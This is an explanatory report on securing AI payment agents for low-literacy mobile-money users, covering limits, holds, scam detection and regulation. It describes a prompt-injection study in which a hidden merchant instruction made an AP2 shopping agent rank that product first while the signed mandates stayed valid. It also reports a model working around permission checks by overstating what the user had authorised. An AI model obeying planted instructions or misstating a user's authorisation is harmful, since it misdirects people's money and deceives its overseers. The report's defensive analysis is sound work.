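An attacker can get around this rule by planting a change to the sister's number, so adding or editing a contact needs as much protection as a payment. The agent should accept a new number only when the trader asks for the change, and code should then check the registered name. A supplier already on her contact list can also print an inflated total on a bill, and the rule won't catch this because the recipient is correct.

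The third gap is that people do have to pay strangers. For an electricity bill, code can look up the company in the provider's list of registered billers and get the amount owed from the company's system. For a new supplier, there may be nothing to look up, and the trader has to vouch for the details herself. If she only said "yes" to the amount on the bill, the agent would be trusting that number without having learned anything new, so it should first ask her what she agreed to pay for the onions.

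### Checks before sending

Just before the money is sent, code can check that the user requested a payment and didn't just ask a question, that the recipient and amount match what she said, and that nothing has changed since she approved the draft. Mao and colleagues call this kind of check the most robust single defence. Their main objection is that it takes time in fast-moving markets, but a trader paying for onions can wait another second.

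The model must not be able to switch these checks off. According to the commentary on Anthropic's September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the Mythos model sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task, including by overstating what the user had authorised. A check that runs on the provider's side and refuses the payment if the evidence is missing doesn't depend on the model following the rules.

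Asking a second language model to review the payment is weaker, because the same planted text may manipulate both models. Even good code can only check a payment against preset rules. It can block a transfer to an unknown number, but it can't detect that a merchant's page has steered the trader towards the wrong sack of rice.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases through AI agents. It documents each stage of a purchase in a digitally signed record called a mandate. The intent mandate states what the user wants, the cart mandate lists the goods and the price, and the payment mandate authorises the transfer.

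Software signs a record by combining its contents with a secret key to produce a code that others can check without knowing the key. If anyone changes even one digit of the record, the check fails, so a valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed exactly this record. This protects well against a faulty or hostile program that swaps the account number after the user has approved the payment.

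But an attacker who influences the record before she signs it doesn't need to change it afterwards. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) showed this with a working AP2 shopping system built from four AI agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the user asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten normal trials, the system ranked sensible products first. In ten more, a merchant's product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, and the system did so every time. In six of those ten, the result clearly contradicted the user's request, though the signed records were valid throughout.

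In a third set of ten trials, the attacker was a user who typed requests for other customers' data. The system exposed such data twice and made a partial attempt three more times. In one failure, it accepted the user's claimed identity without verifying it. The model should not decide which accounts a user can access, since ordinary code can restrict access to the logged-in account.

The rates are rough because there were only ten trials. The ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70 percent, and the two out of ten with anything from 3 to 56 percent. Debi and colleagues also used only one request and one model, and they measured which product came first, not whether money went to the wrong account. The user still had to approve the cart. That approval is a real check for a user who can scan a page of shoes, but a much weaker one for a user who hears only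 the first suggestion, because the ranking nearly determines what they choose.

None of the other payment protocols that Mao and colleagues compared protects the language model itself either. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the main unsolved problems of payments between agents.

If the agent's own software can use the signing key, a planted instruction can make it sign a record, and the signature then proves only that the agent signed. The key should stay in a protected part of the phone or with the provider, and work only after the trader enters her PIN or fingerprint. Even then, the signature shows only that she approved the record, which could have come from a bill that someone had tampered with.

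### Calls in a copied voice

If a voice service recognised the trader by her voice, she would have nothing to remember or type, but an outsider may be able to imitate her. Software can now produce new sentences in a person's voice from a short recording. People who can't write probably leave more recordings than most, because they send voice notes where others send texts, so anyone in a WhatsApp group with the trader may have enough to copy her voice.

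A stricter voice check rejects more genuine requests. If it wrongly rejects 5 percent of them and the trader makes ten a day, it will turn her away about every other day. The operator will be under pressure to loosen the check, which would also make it easier for an impostor to pass. Asking the caller to repeat random words defeats an old recording, but not software that can speak any sentence the attacker types in her voice. Detectors for artificial speech may catch some cloned voices, though a phone line removes part of the sound they rely on.

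The agent can use the user's voice to understand her request and rely on her phone and PIN to confirm her identity, so an impostor with a perfect copy of her voice would still need both. The request should come from her registered phone, which the service can verify through the SIM card or a key stored in the app. The number shown on an incoming call is poor evidence because callers can fake it. She then types her PIN into the provider's own prompt.

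If the agent drafted payments for any caller who sounded right, the provider's prompt would appear on the trader's phone while she was serving customers, and she might type her PIN out of habit. The agent should therefore refuse to start a payment or change her contacts or registered number on a call from another phone.

This makes things harder for honest users. A trader whose phone is broken can't borrow her neighbour's to pay a supplier, and replacing a lost phone may mean taking her identity card to a shop. A SIM swap gives a thief her number but not the key stored in her old handset. However, a relative who has both her phone and her PIN passes every check, and so does the trader herself if a stranger on another phone is telling her what to say.

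## What should the agent do when the user is being deceived?

A trader following a stranger's instructions passes every security check because she is the account holder and wants the payment to go through. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), victims sent the money themselves in 80.8 percent of the scams reported there in the first half of 2026, and in most cases the scammers never controlled the account.

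Better confirmation doesn't help when the trader is being deceived, because the fraudster has changed what she wants to do. If a caller convinces her that he sent her 2,850 shillings by mistake, she will give the agent his name and the right amount, and the registered name will match because he told her what it was. Even a warning that she may not get the money back won't stop her, since she thinks the money is his.

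### Telling scams from genuine messages

Banks and phone companies usually respond to fraud by teaching customers to recognise it. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues tested this approach in an online experiment with 1,000 Kenyans (*Can you spot a scam?*, 2023). They collected real text messages from Twitter and a Kenyan Facebook group about fraud, and chose ones that were hard to classify. Each participant judged eight scams and four genuine messages from banks and phone companies.

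*Can providing information to consumers about scams mitigate victimization?*, a summary from Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that participants classified an average of 8.6 out of 12 messages correctly, and only 2 percent classified all 12 correctly. Calling every message a scam would have scored eight. That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who recognised 67 percent of the genuine messages as well as 73 percent of the scams. But they still mistook a third of the genuine messages for scams.

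After the first six messages, half the participants saw tips like those Kenyan companies publish. The tips warned about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN or password. On the other six, people who had seen the tips recognised 8 percentage points more of the scams than the control group, but 9 points fewer of the genuine messages. Their overall score rose by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Paying participants for correct answers made little difference.

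So the tips mainly made people more suspicious of everything and more confident in their answers. The companies were partly at fault, because two of the four genuine messages had features the tips warned about.

The participants were very different from the trader. All of them could read, 99 percent had internet access on their phones, and 73 percent had some education beyond secondary school. The tips seemed to help only the better educated and people who used many digital services, so a low-literacy user would probably gain even less. Someone who hears a message read aloud can't notice its spelling mistakes. The scores are a poorer guide to how the trader would do, because the messages were unusually hard and participants saw them without context, whereas she may know whether she was expecting a payment.

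### Practice instead of tips

Training works better when people practise. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to a 15-minute game about scams, awareness videos and tips, or an unrelated game. The scam game improved people's ability to identify scams more than the videos did, and the improvement was still there 21 days later. Players also became more suspicious of genuine offers at first, but that wore off.

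The most relevant trial for low-literacy users involved 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda. Bird and Mazer (2026), in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, tested an audio story that people could play on any basic phone by pressing keys. Listeners decided how a couple with a small business should respond to scams, then heard what happened. The story taught them to stop, check with someone they trust, and act.

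Six to nine months later, 5.7 percent of trained users reported losing money to fraud in the previous six months, compared with 7.1 percent of the others, according to IPA's *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*. That is about one fewer victim for every 71 people trained. Bird and Mazer's brief describes this as a 20 percent reduction in money lost, but the figure matches the fall in the number of victims. Text reminders had no significant effect on the skills of people who hadn't played.

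An operator could have the agent offer new users a story like this. But training reduced the number of people who lost money by only a fifth, so the agent also has to help while the fraud is happening.

The timing and form of that help may matter. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) played a scripted call from a fake prosecutor to 98 people in Korea. Some heard no warning, some got one when the caller asked for financial information, and some got a prediction, at each stage of the call, of what the caller would say next. By the end, average suspicion was 4.43 without a warning, 5.63 with one warning and 5.73 with the predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step help works best, but its final score was only 0.10 higher than the single warning's. They measured suspicion rather than payments, and had told everyone that the caller might be a scammer.

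### A false refund, checked against the balance

A leaflet can tell the trader to beware of false refunds, but it can't check whether she received any money. An AI agent can.

Suppose a user gets a text with a fake receipt for a transfer of 2,850 shillings from a Brian Mwangi. He phones, says he needs the money for his daughter's medicine, and stays on the line while she tells the agent to send it back.

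Before drafting a payment, code searches the provider's own records for the incoming 2,850 shillings and finds nothing. The app also detects, without listening, that the phone is in a call. The agent tells her, "No payment of 2,850 shillings has reached your account. If you send this, it will be your own money." It doesn't say her balance aloud, because the caller may hear it.

The caller says the network is slow. That could be true, and the agent doesn't have to decide whether it is. It tells the user that if the money does arrive, the provider can return it to the caller, so she doesn't need to send anything. Then it asks her, "Do you know this man?"

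The agent should offer to call the provider once the user has hung up, using a number the operator stored in advance and never one from a text or the caller.

The caller might now tell her to say the money is for a supplier, and nothing in the records contradicts this. Code therefore has to record that she tried to send the same amount to the same number three minutes ago, and treat the second request as part of the first. While the call continues, a request should still be treated as suspicious even if she gives a different number.

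If Brian Mwangi did send the money, the agent should ask the provider to reverse his payment instead of drafting a new payment to him, so that he can't get the money back twice.

Other pretexts are harder to check. When someone texts her that her son needs a calculator for tomorrow's exam, the agent can recognise a common story but has no record to disprove it. It can offer to ring her son or the school on a number she saved earlier. It can also reduce the time pressure by offering to keep the draft until she has spoken to them. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that time pressure was the factor most strongly associated with paying, although it doesn't show that removing that pressure would prevent payments.

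The agent should ask its questions one at a time, because each answer may make the next question unnecessary. The provider could also help the agent identify callers who pose as its staff. Singapore's major retail banks now send an in-app notification when they call a customer. An agent with access to the same information could tell the trader that the caller isn't from her provider.

### How well models recognise a scam

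When a payment has no record to check, the agent depends on a model's judgement of the story behind it. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on many kinds of real scams. Larger models generally did better, though good instructions helped the smaller ones considerably. General models also handled unfamiliar scams better than models trained specifically on scam data.

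Models can catch most scams and still be unusable because they flag too many genuine messages as scams. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) reports a Korean test in which two commercial models classified 97 and 87 percent of messages correctly. The less accurate one, Gemini, labelled 351 of 1,426 genuine messages as scams, while the other mislabelled 38. Two smaller models that the researchers had trained on labelled scam data made only four such mistakes each.

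Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in phone calls. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku missed almost no scams, but they wrongly flagged about 20, 58 and 66 percent of the genuine conversations, respectively. These percentages assume that half of the test conversations were genuine, as in the full dataset. The test was hard because the genuine conversations were about real police summonses, and the three models are now old. A small Korean model trained for the task wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the genuine conversations.

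The evidence for African languages is limited. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* (2026) reports that two simple classifiers made no mistakes on messages held back for testing. But the dataset had only 220 messages, many built from templates, and the reported scores imply that 44 were used for testing. Even if all 44 had been legitimate, a perfect score would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of more than 6 percent. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Fraudulent SMSs in Chichewa* (2025), from Malawi, required building a dataset first, because so little text and software exists for most African languages.

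Some larger tests in African and Indian languages measure whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they protect users from deception. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes a Kenyan test of whether AI agents refuse risky tasks, including fraud, in Swahili. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) translates 50 harmful requests into Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali and checks whether models refuse them. A model could pass both tests by refusing to write a fraudulent text and still help the trader pay the man who sent her one.

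Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, gave seven models 100 Turkish phone conversations, some of them scams. The models did better with transcripts than with audio, and automatic transcripts worked about as well as ones that a native speaker had corrected. This is encouraging for speech-based agents. A scam unfolds over many sentences, so a few misheard words probably matter less than they do in an amount. However, the sample was small, and speech recognition is much better for Turkish than for Fulani.

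A model can also wait before deciding. The system in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) assesses a call after each speaker's turn and can return "uncertain" when it has too little information. In that case, a payment agent could ask the user another question.

### Eleven false alarms for each fraud

Most payments are genuine, so even a good detector's alarms are usually false. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 percent of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 payments, it would catch 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 genuine ones, which is about 11 false alarms for each true one.

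The result depends heavily on the share of genuine payments that the detector flags. The table keeps the other assumptions the same and uses the error rates from the Korean test of messages. Those rates may not apply to payments, but they show how much the result can vary.

| Genuine payments flagged | False alarms per 100,000 payments | False alarms for each fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28% (models trained on scam data) | 280 | 3 |
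| 1% (the example above) | 999 | 11 |
| 2.7% (better commercial model) | 2,662 | 30 |
| 24.6% (Gemini) | 24,590 | 273 |

Fraud may also be much rarer than 1 payment in 1,000 for a busy user. In the Kenyan market survey, 14 percent of respondents lost money to fraud in a year. If each victim lost the money in a single payment, about 1 payment in 740 would be fraudulent for people who make two payments a week, but only about 1 in 26,000 for a trader who makes ten a day. With the same detector, the trader would get about 290 false alarms for each true one.

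She would still get only about one false alarm every ten days. That's tolerable if the alarm is a short question, but not if the agent blocks her payment to a supplier whose lorry is about to leave. Frequent false alarms also add to approval fatigue. *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, suggests that fewer, better-targeted warnings could reduce it.

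The easiest way to target warnings is by recipient. If a fifth of the 100,000 payments go to new recipients, and all of the fraud is among them, the agent doesn't need to check the other 80,000. The detector then catches the same 90 frauds with 199 false alarms, or about two per fraud caught. But it would miss a fraudster whom the user had already paid.

### May the agent refuse?

Few people would dispute that the agent should tell the trader that no money has arrived, but it is harder to say what the agent should do if she still wants to pay.

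Mothership (2026) reports that a 75-year-old woman in Singapore lost about S$600,000 over three to four years to a man posing as Elon Musk. The scam ended only when the police restricted her bank accounts. A 2025 law lets the police do this when they have reason to believe that someone will send money to a scammer. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* describes these restriction orders as a last resort that lasts 30 days and can be renewed five times.

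The police have used this power sparingly. By 15 February 2026 they had issued 12 orders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved it. Two orders had ended because the police had used up all the extensions, so those victims may still have believed the scammer. The banks said that restricting only some transactions would require major changes to their systems. An AI agent could do that more easily, for example by declining to pay one recipient while still paying the electricity bill.

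A user who believes a lie about her own balance isn't making the choice she thinks she is making, so correcting the lie respects her wishes. This is a good argument for telling her the truth, but a weaker one for refusing the transaction once she knows it, and it doesn't support refusing because a model classifies her story as suspicious. The objection to refusing is that the money is hers. Low-literacy users already depend on relatives and cash agents who may think they know better, and an AI agent that overrules them adds another. She may also have information that the AI agent lacks.

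The agent should therefore treat what it knows differently from what it suspects. If the records show that no refund is due, or the provider has confirmed that the recipient's account belongs to a scammer, the agent can decline the payment, explain why and connect the user to a person who can overrule it. If it only suspects fraud, it should ask its questions and perhaps hold the payment for a while, but let her make the final decision. This rule will let some frauds through, including long-running romance scams in which the victim insists that she knows the recipient.

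A refusal may not stop the payment. The trader can still dial the provider's menu while the caller tells her which keys to press, and nobody will ask her any questions. If a user can't work the menu even with directions, a refusal effectively freezes her account. Both are reasons to keep the user talking to the agent or a human for as long as possible.

#### Unusual but genuine payments

False alarms may affect some groups of users more than others. Vota (2026), in *3 Reasons African Mobile Money Programs Have a $1.7 Trillion AI Problem*, argues that fraud detectors learn mostly from frequent, urban and male users. They could mistake a rural woman for a thief if she makes her first payments at odd times and for unusual amounts. Vota can't show that this happens, because no major African provider has published its false-alarm rates by gender or region. Members of parliament in Singapore raised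 a related worry while debating new police powers, that innocent people could lose access to their accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that stronger British controls on authorised payment fraud seem to have made some payments harder, with limited evidence of serious wider harm. But British customers mostly have a card or a second account to fall back on, while many mobile money users have no other account. Fraud excludes people too. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026) warns that victims who lose trust may give up formal finance altogether. An operator has to measure the effect of its own controls by counting false alarms separately for new, rural and female users, and relax the detector if one group gets far more of them.

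#### Reading her messages

To recognise a pretext, the agent has to know what the stranger said, and the surest way to find out is to read every message and listen to every call. An operator could then learn about the debts, illnesses and quarrels of the user and of other people who never agreed to be monitored. The best argument for monitoring despite this risk is that scam victims lose privacy as well as money, and that software can remove personal details before it looks for fraud. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes an adjustable tool that does this for phone calls.

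But the most useful checks don't require constant monitoring. The balance check uses only payment records, and the agent can detect a call without listening to it. For the rest, the agent can examine a message when the user forwards it, or ask her what the caller wants. It will miss some scams this way, mostly when the caller has told her to lie, but that seems better than recording a family's conversations.

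### When somebody is threatening her

Jones and colleagues define authorised payment fraud to also include payments made under threat. If a fake prosecutor phones the trader and threatens her with arrest, the threat works only while she believes him. The agent can tell her to hang up and offer to call the police on their public number. It should expect him to counter the warning, perhaps with forged court documents, as Kim and colleagues note scammers may do.

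A husband or robber standing beside her is different, because he can hurt her. If the agent says aloud that the payment looks suspicious, he may blame her for the delay. Reading out the balance tells him how much more he can demand. Even asking "Is somebody forcing you?" over a loudspeaker is dangerous, and she would have to answer no.

The agent often can't tell whether the user is being tricked or forced, so its first response has to be safe in both cases. It can use the same neutral wording for every unusual payment and ask her to answer by pressing a key while she holds the phone to her ear. The operator could also offer a second PIN that makes the payment as usual but quietly alerts someone she chose beforehand. A robber probably won't know which PIN she typed, but a husband who helped set up the phone might, so she should be able to choose the PIN and the contact without him.

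A fixed payment limit also helps when a man is coercing the user in person, because nobody in the room can change it and he has less reason to blame her. If she signals that she is in danger and the payment is below the limit, the agent should make it without arguing. She can report it after he leaves.

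## How much should the agent be allowed to do without asking?

A limit or delay that the user set up beforehand can protect her even after the other safeguards have failed. If the agent mishears the amount or is manipulated by text on a bill, or if a caller fools the user herself, a limit still caps the loss and a delay gives someone time to notice.

An agent pays without asking when it acts under a mandate, which is permission the user gave in advance. Letting it make small payments this way reduces approval fatigue, because it asks the user only about larger ones. But low-literacy users tend to learn of wrong payments late. The agent should therefore pay without asking only if the amount is small, the user has already approved the recipient, and the total stays below what she could afford to lose.

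During a delay, or hold, the provider keeps the money on the payer's side after she approves the payment, so she can still cancel it without the recipient's consent. M-PESA allows this for only 25 seconds. A limit blocks further payments once it is reached, but it doesn't make any payment reversible.

### Setting the limits

A cap on each payment does little by itself. If the cap is 1,000 shillings, an outsider who controls the agent can still send 5,000 in five payments. A daily cap prevents that, but losses can still add up until the user notices. If the daily cap is 1,500 shillings and she notices after three days, the outsider can take 4,500. The operator can reduce this loss by lowering the cap or by phoning the user every evening to read out the day's payments. The cap should cover the past 24 hours instead of the calendar day, or the outsider could spend one day's allowance just before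 midnight and the next just after.

In November 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, published draft rules that would give bank customers most of these controls. Customers could set a maximum for each payment, each recipient and each day, and choose hours when a payment channel stays off (MK, 2026, *RBI draft*). The cap per recipient matters because a fraudster can ask for several small payments instead of one large one.

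The agent also needs a short list of recipients it may pay without asking, such as the landlord and two regular suppliers. Each permission should have an end date, because a user who can't read her settings may forget she gave it. When it expires, the agent should ask her again rather than renew it on its own.

The provider has to enforce the agent's limits, since planted text could override limits that exist only in the agent's instructions. If a user lowers a limit, the change should apply at once. An increase should take effect only after a day, because a fraudster who can talk a user into a payment can probably talk her into raising a limit too.

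### Schemes that already let someone else pay

India's UPI Circle lets an account holder authorise up to five trusted people to pay from her account. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, sets out the terms in *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024). Under full delegation, a trusted person can spend up to 5,000 rupees at a time and 15,000 rupees (about $158) a month without asking her. Under partial delegation, that person starts the payment and the account holder completes it with her PIN.

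The NPCI circular that TaxGuru (2024) reproduces adds a limit of 5,000 rupees a day for the first 24 hours after the two people link their accounts. The account holder can see every payment, and NPCI states that she can withdraw the permission at any time.

If an AI agent replaces the person to whom a user delegates payments, the user still approves each payment under partial delegation, but not under full delegation. NPCI wrote its delegation rules for humans. For example, they require the delegate to unlock the app with a passcode, fingerprint or face. Software can enter a passcode, but a correct passcode doesn't show whose instructions the software is following.

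Safaricom, the company behind M-PESA, added a similar service called Shiriki Pay in January 2026. An account holder can name two people who may pay from her balance, up to a monthly limit. TechCabal's *We tested M-PESA’s latest feature Shiriki Pay. Here’s how it works* reports that, in its test, those people could also send money to private individuals, which the set-up screens don't disclose. A user could therefore allow transfers to strangers while thinking she had allowed only payments to shops. An agent that asks for a mandate should name everything the mandate permits, especially for a user who can't check the terms herself. Shiriki Pay also runs inside the M-PESA app, so people who use only the text menu can't use it.

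UPI Reserve Pay restricts the recipient as well as the amount. The customer reserves up to 10,000 rupees for one merchant, for up to 90 days, and enters her PIN once. The merchant can then take several payments until the money or the time runs out, as Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* explains. A manipulated agent can't send this money to anyone else, though it can still order the wrong items from that merchant.

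The drawback is that the customer can't spend the reserved money on anything else. Razorpay, a payment company, tells merchants that the reserve ensures they get paid whatever happens to the customer's finances. A customer with little cash could be unable to pay a doctor because the money is reserved for a grocer.

She may also have trouble getting the money back early. NPCI's *Brand Guideline* requires a cancel option in the merchant's app and shows how to remove a reserve in the UPI app. But *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* from Pine Labs, another payment company, states that customers cannot remove a reserve in the UPI app and must contact the merchant. If that is how it works in practice, she needs the merchant's help to release her own money. NPCI also requires a notification at every debit, but the agent would have to read it aloud if she can't read it.

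### India's ChatGPT pilot and what followed

In October 2025, Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI announced a pilot for shopping inside ChatGPT that used UPI Circle and Reserve Pay. In Razorpay's (2025) example, a customer asks for the ingredients for a Thai curry, the agent finds them at the online grocer Bigbasket, and a single confirmation places the order. Razorpay promised real-time tracking and "instant revocation". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *UPI Meets ChatGPT in India’s Agentic Payments Pilot*, users would set their spending limits once and then face fewer repeat checks.

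BusinessGhana's *India pilots AI chatbot-led e-commerce with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in the mix* reported that Razorpay expected a broader rollout within a couple of months and versions for Gemini and Claude within weeks. The partners don't appear to have published any results, so it is unclear how often the agent bought the wrong thing or whether revocation was as fast as Razorpay promised.

NPCI then worked on the Unified Agentic Protocol, a national standard for registering AI agents and checking what each one may do. The protocol would let agents make small payments without approval each time, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that the protocol, like the pilot, would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and that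 banks might change the reserve's ceiling and 90-day validity for AI agents.

NPCI planned to launch the protocol on 10 September 2026 but told the industry the evening before that it would not. The RBI had not cleared it, and Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that NPCI expected to spend a few more months on concerns such as user protection. Private companies had already gone ahead. In June, Pine Labs launched a protocol that lets an agent pay without further authentication after the customer authorises it once. Its first use was buying gold at a target price, according to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026).

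In Singapore, AXS, a payment company with more than 800 billing organisations on its network, is working with Visa and Mastercard to let AI agents pay bills with the user's approval. *AXS, Visa and Mastercard partner to let AI agents pay bills* (Chee, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent checked the amount and the card with the customer, who then approved the payment with a face scan. The agent receives a one-time code that works only for that transaction, never the card details, and the system blocks any amount other than the one the customer approved. Customers can also set limits and choose which transactions to permit.

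Every recipient is a registered organisation, so a wrong digit can't send the money to a private person, though it could pay a neighbour's electricity bill. AXS has not given a launch date.

### When a hold is worth the wait

A hold helps if the payment is wrong and costs something if it is genuine. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes through, *r* the share of that loss a hold would prevent, and *D* the cost of delaying a genuine payment. On average, a hold prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L* and imposes a cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*. The provider should therefore hold the payment when

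*p* × *r* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

If the trader's 5,000-shilling payment has a 2 percent chance of error and a hold would prevent 60 percent of the loss, the left side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 5,000, or 60 shillings. If waiting an hour causes her sister trouble worth 20 shillings, the right side is 0.98 × 20, or 19.6 shillings, and the hold is worthwhile. If the money is for urgent medicine and the delay does 200 shillings' worth of harm, the right side is 196 shillings and the agent should send the payment at once. The two sides are equal when the harm from the delay is about 61 shillings.

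Most payments are much less likely to be wrong than that. The table applies the rule to the earlier example of a fraud detector that raises 11 false alarms for each fraud it catches. The second row again assumes that all the fraud occurs in the fifth of payments that go to new recipients. *L* and *r* stay the same.

| Payment | Chance that it is fraudulent | Hold only if the delay costs less than |
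|---|---|---|
| The detector raises no alarm | 0.01% | 0.3 shillings |
| Any first payment to a new recipient | 0.5% | 15 shillings |
| The detector raises an alarm | 8.3% | 270 shillings |

Holding every payment would be a bad idea, and even holding every first payment is hard to justify by fraud risk alone. First payments are also more likely to go to a wrong number, which would raise the threshold. After an alarm, a hold is worthwhile unless the payment is urgent.

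The 60 percent estimate may be too high. An hour's hold prevents a loss only if someone discovers the mistake within that hour, but the trader usually finds out in the evening, when her sister phones. If the agent just waits, *r* could be as low as 10 percent. The left side then falls from 60 shillings to 10, and the hold isn't worthwhile even if the delay costs only 20 shillings. So the agent should use the hour to call the sister on her known number, or remind the trader to do so. To help against a fraudster, the hold also has to last longer than his phone call.

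#### What a loss costs a poor user

For poor users, *L* should be larger than the payment. In the Kenyan market survey, 81 percent of respondents would have struggled to raise $100 within 30 days, so a trader who loses 5,000 shillings may have to borrow at a high rate or leave her stall half empty. If she then earns 400 shillings less a day for ten days, her total loss is 9,000 shillings, and the break-even delay cost rises from 61 to about 110 shillings. Since most respondents would have struggled to raise even $100, UPI Circle's monthly ceiling of $158 is probably too high a default for these users.

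But a lack of cash makes waiting more harmful too. If the sister has no other money for food, an hour's delay can mean a missed meal, and a day's delay a child sent home from school. Because poverty raises both sides of the inequality, poor users don't necessarily need more holds, and a hold on the wrong payment harms them more than it would a richer customer.

The agent can ask whether the money has to arrive within the hour, but fraudsters create urgency, so a deceived user will also say yes. It could instead offer to send part of the money now and hold the rest. If the payment is for medicine, the user could pay the pharmacy's registered business account directly, which is less risky than sending money to a stranger.

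Low caps can exclude people in a similar way. A trader who buys 20,000 shillings' worth of stock every Monday can't use a service that caps payments at 5,000, and will go back to carrying cash. This is mainly a problem when the cap applies to all her payments. If it applies only to payments the agent makes without asking, she can still make the Monday payment by approving it when the agent asks and entering her PIN.

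### Holds in law

*Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*, an April 2026 discussion paper from the RBI, compares the rules in several countries. In the United Kingdom, 2024 regulations let a payment provider hold a payment for up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but it must notify the payer and explain why. Singapore's banks must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after certain risky steps, such as activating digital banking on a new device or making a first transfer to a new recipient. During that period, they may suspend or limit outgoing payments.

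The British rule requires evidence about the particular payment, so it should delay fewer genuine payments than the Singaporean rule. But the Singaporean rule is easier to explain to a user because it requires no judgement about fraud.

The RBI proposed a broader measure for India, a one-hour hold on most transfers above 10,000 rupees between people or small businesses. Payers could cancel during the hour, and they could exempt trusted recipients or urgent payments. The RBI acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to use the exemption. Payment Expert (2026) notes that some British banks, including Monzo, had already offered a similar feature.

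The RBI chose 10,000 rupees because payments above that amount made up 98.5 percent of the money lost in reported frauds, though they were only about 45 percent of the cases. If those shares apply to the 2.8 million frauds and 229 billion rupees reported in 2025, the hold would have missed about 1.5 million cases, with an average loss of about 2,200 rupees, or $24. That is close to the median losses in Kenya and Uganda, so the threshold would miss the losses typical of poorer users.

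The RBI's November draft dropped the mandatory hour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Four days later, the RBI finalised separate rules that let banks temporarily hold amounts or accounts linked to suspected fraud. The rules take effect in July 2027, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026).

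These later rules can stop money after it has left the victim's account, but they can also freeze a payment to an honest person, such as a trader who sold rice to a fraudster. The September draft gave customers 20 days to explain such transactions, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). If the bank sends a written notice to a customer who can't read it, those 20 days may pass before she knows she has to answer. An agent that reads such notices aloud and helps her reply would be useful.

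### Giving a relative a say

A second approver can catch fraud that the user misses, because the fraudster usually isn't talking to both of them. Under the RBI's November draft, any bank customer could nominate an adult to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. The bank would cancel the transfer if that person didn't approve it within an hour. The rule would not cover UPI transfers or payments to merchants, so it would do little for a user who pays mainly through UPI.

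In April, the RBI identified two problems with having a trusted person approve payments. That person has no legal interest in the account but can still decide what leaves it, and may not be available when a payment is urgent. If payments lapse after an hour and a daughter answers in time for four out of five, her mother loses one genuine transfer in five. In Ireland, the trusted person has less power. Financial institutions can contact someone the customer has named if they suspect abuse or can't reach the customer, but that person can't make decisions about the account.

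A helper who can block payments can also abuse that power. Under the Indian draft, a controlling husband could stop his wife's transfer just by ignoring his phone.

An operator could reduce the risk by letting the helper delay a payment for a day but not block it. The delay gives the family time to talk to a user who may be falling for a scam, and leaves the decision with her. It won't protect a user who still believes the fraudster the next day. The helper should also have no say over payments to their own account and should not be able to raise a limit.

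Removing a helper is harder to get right. The RBI's April paper proposed a 24-hour wait before a customer could change her trusted person, which would stop a fraudster on the phone from getting her to remove her daughter during the call. But if the helper is a violent husband and the bank notifies him at the start of the wait, he has a day to make her change her mind. The bank should let her remove a helper immediately in person, and shouldn't alert the helper beforehand.

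### Stopping everything at once

A user who realises that something is wrong needs one command that stops all payments. The RBI's November draft would require banks to offer a one-tap "Stop Switch". As MK describes it, the switch blocks every new payment the customer starts, every new mandate and any attempt to register the account on another UPI app. The customer can still receive money. Switching payments back on requires authentication at least as strong as switching them off.

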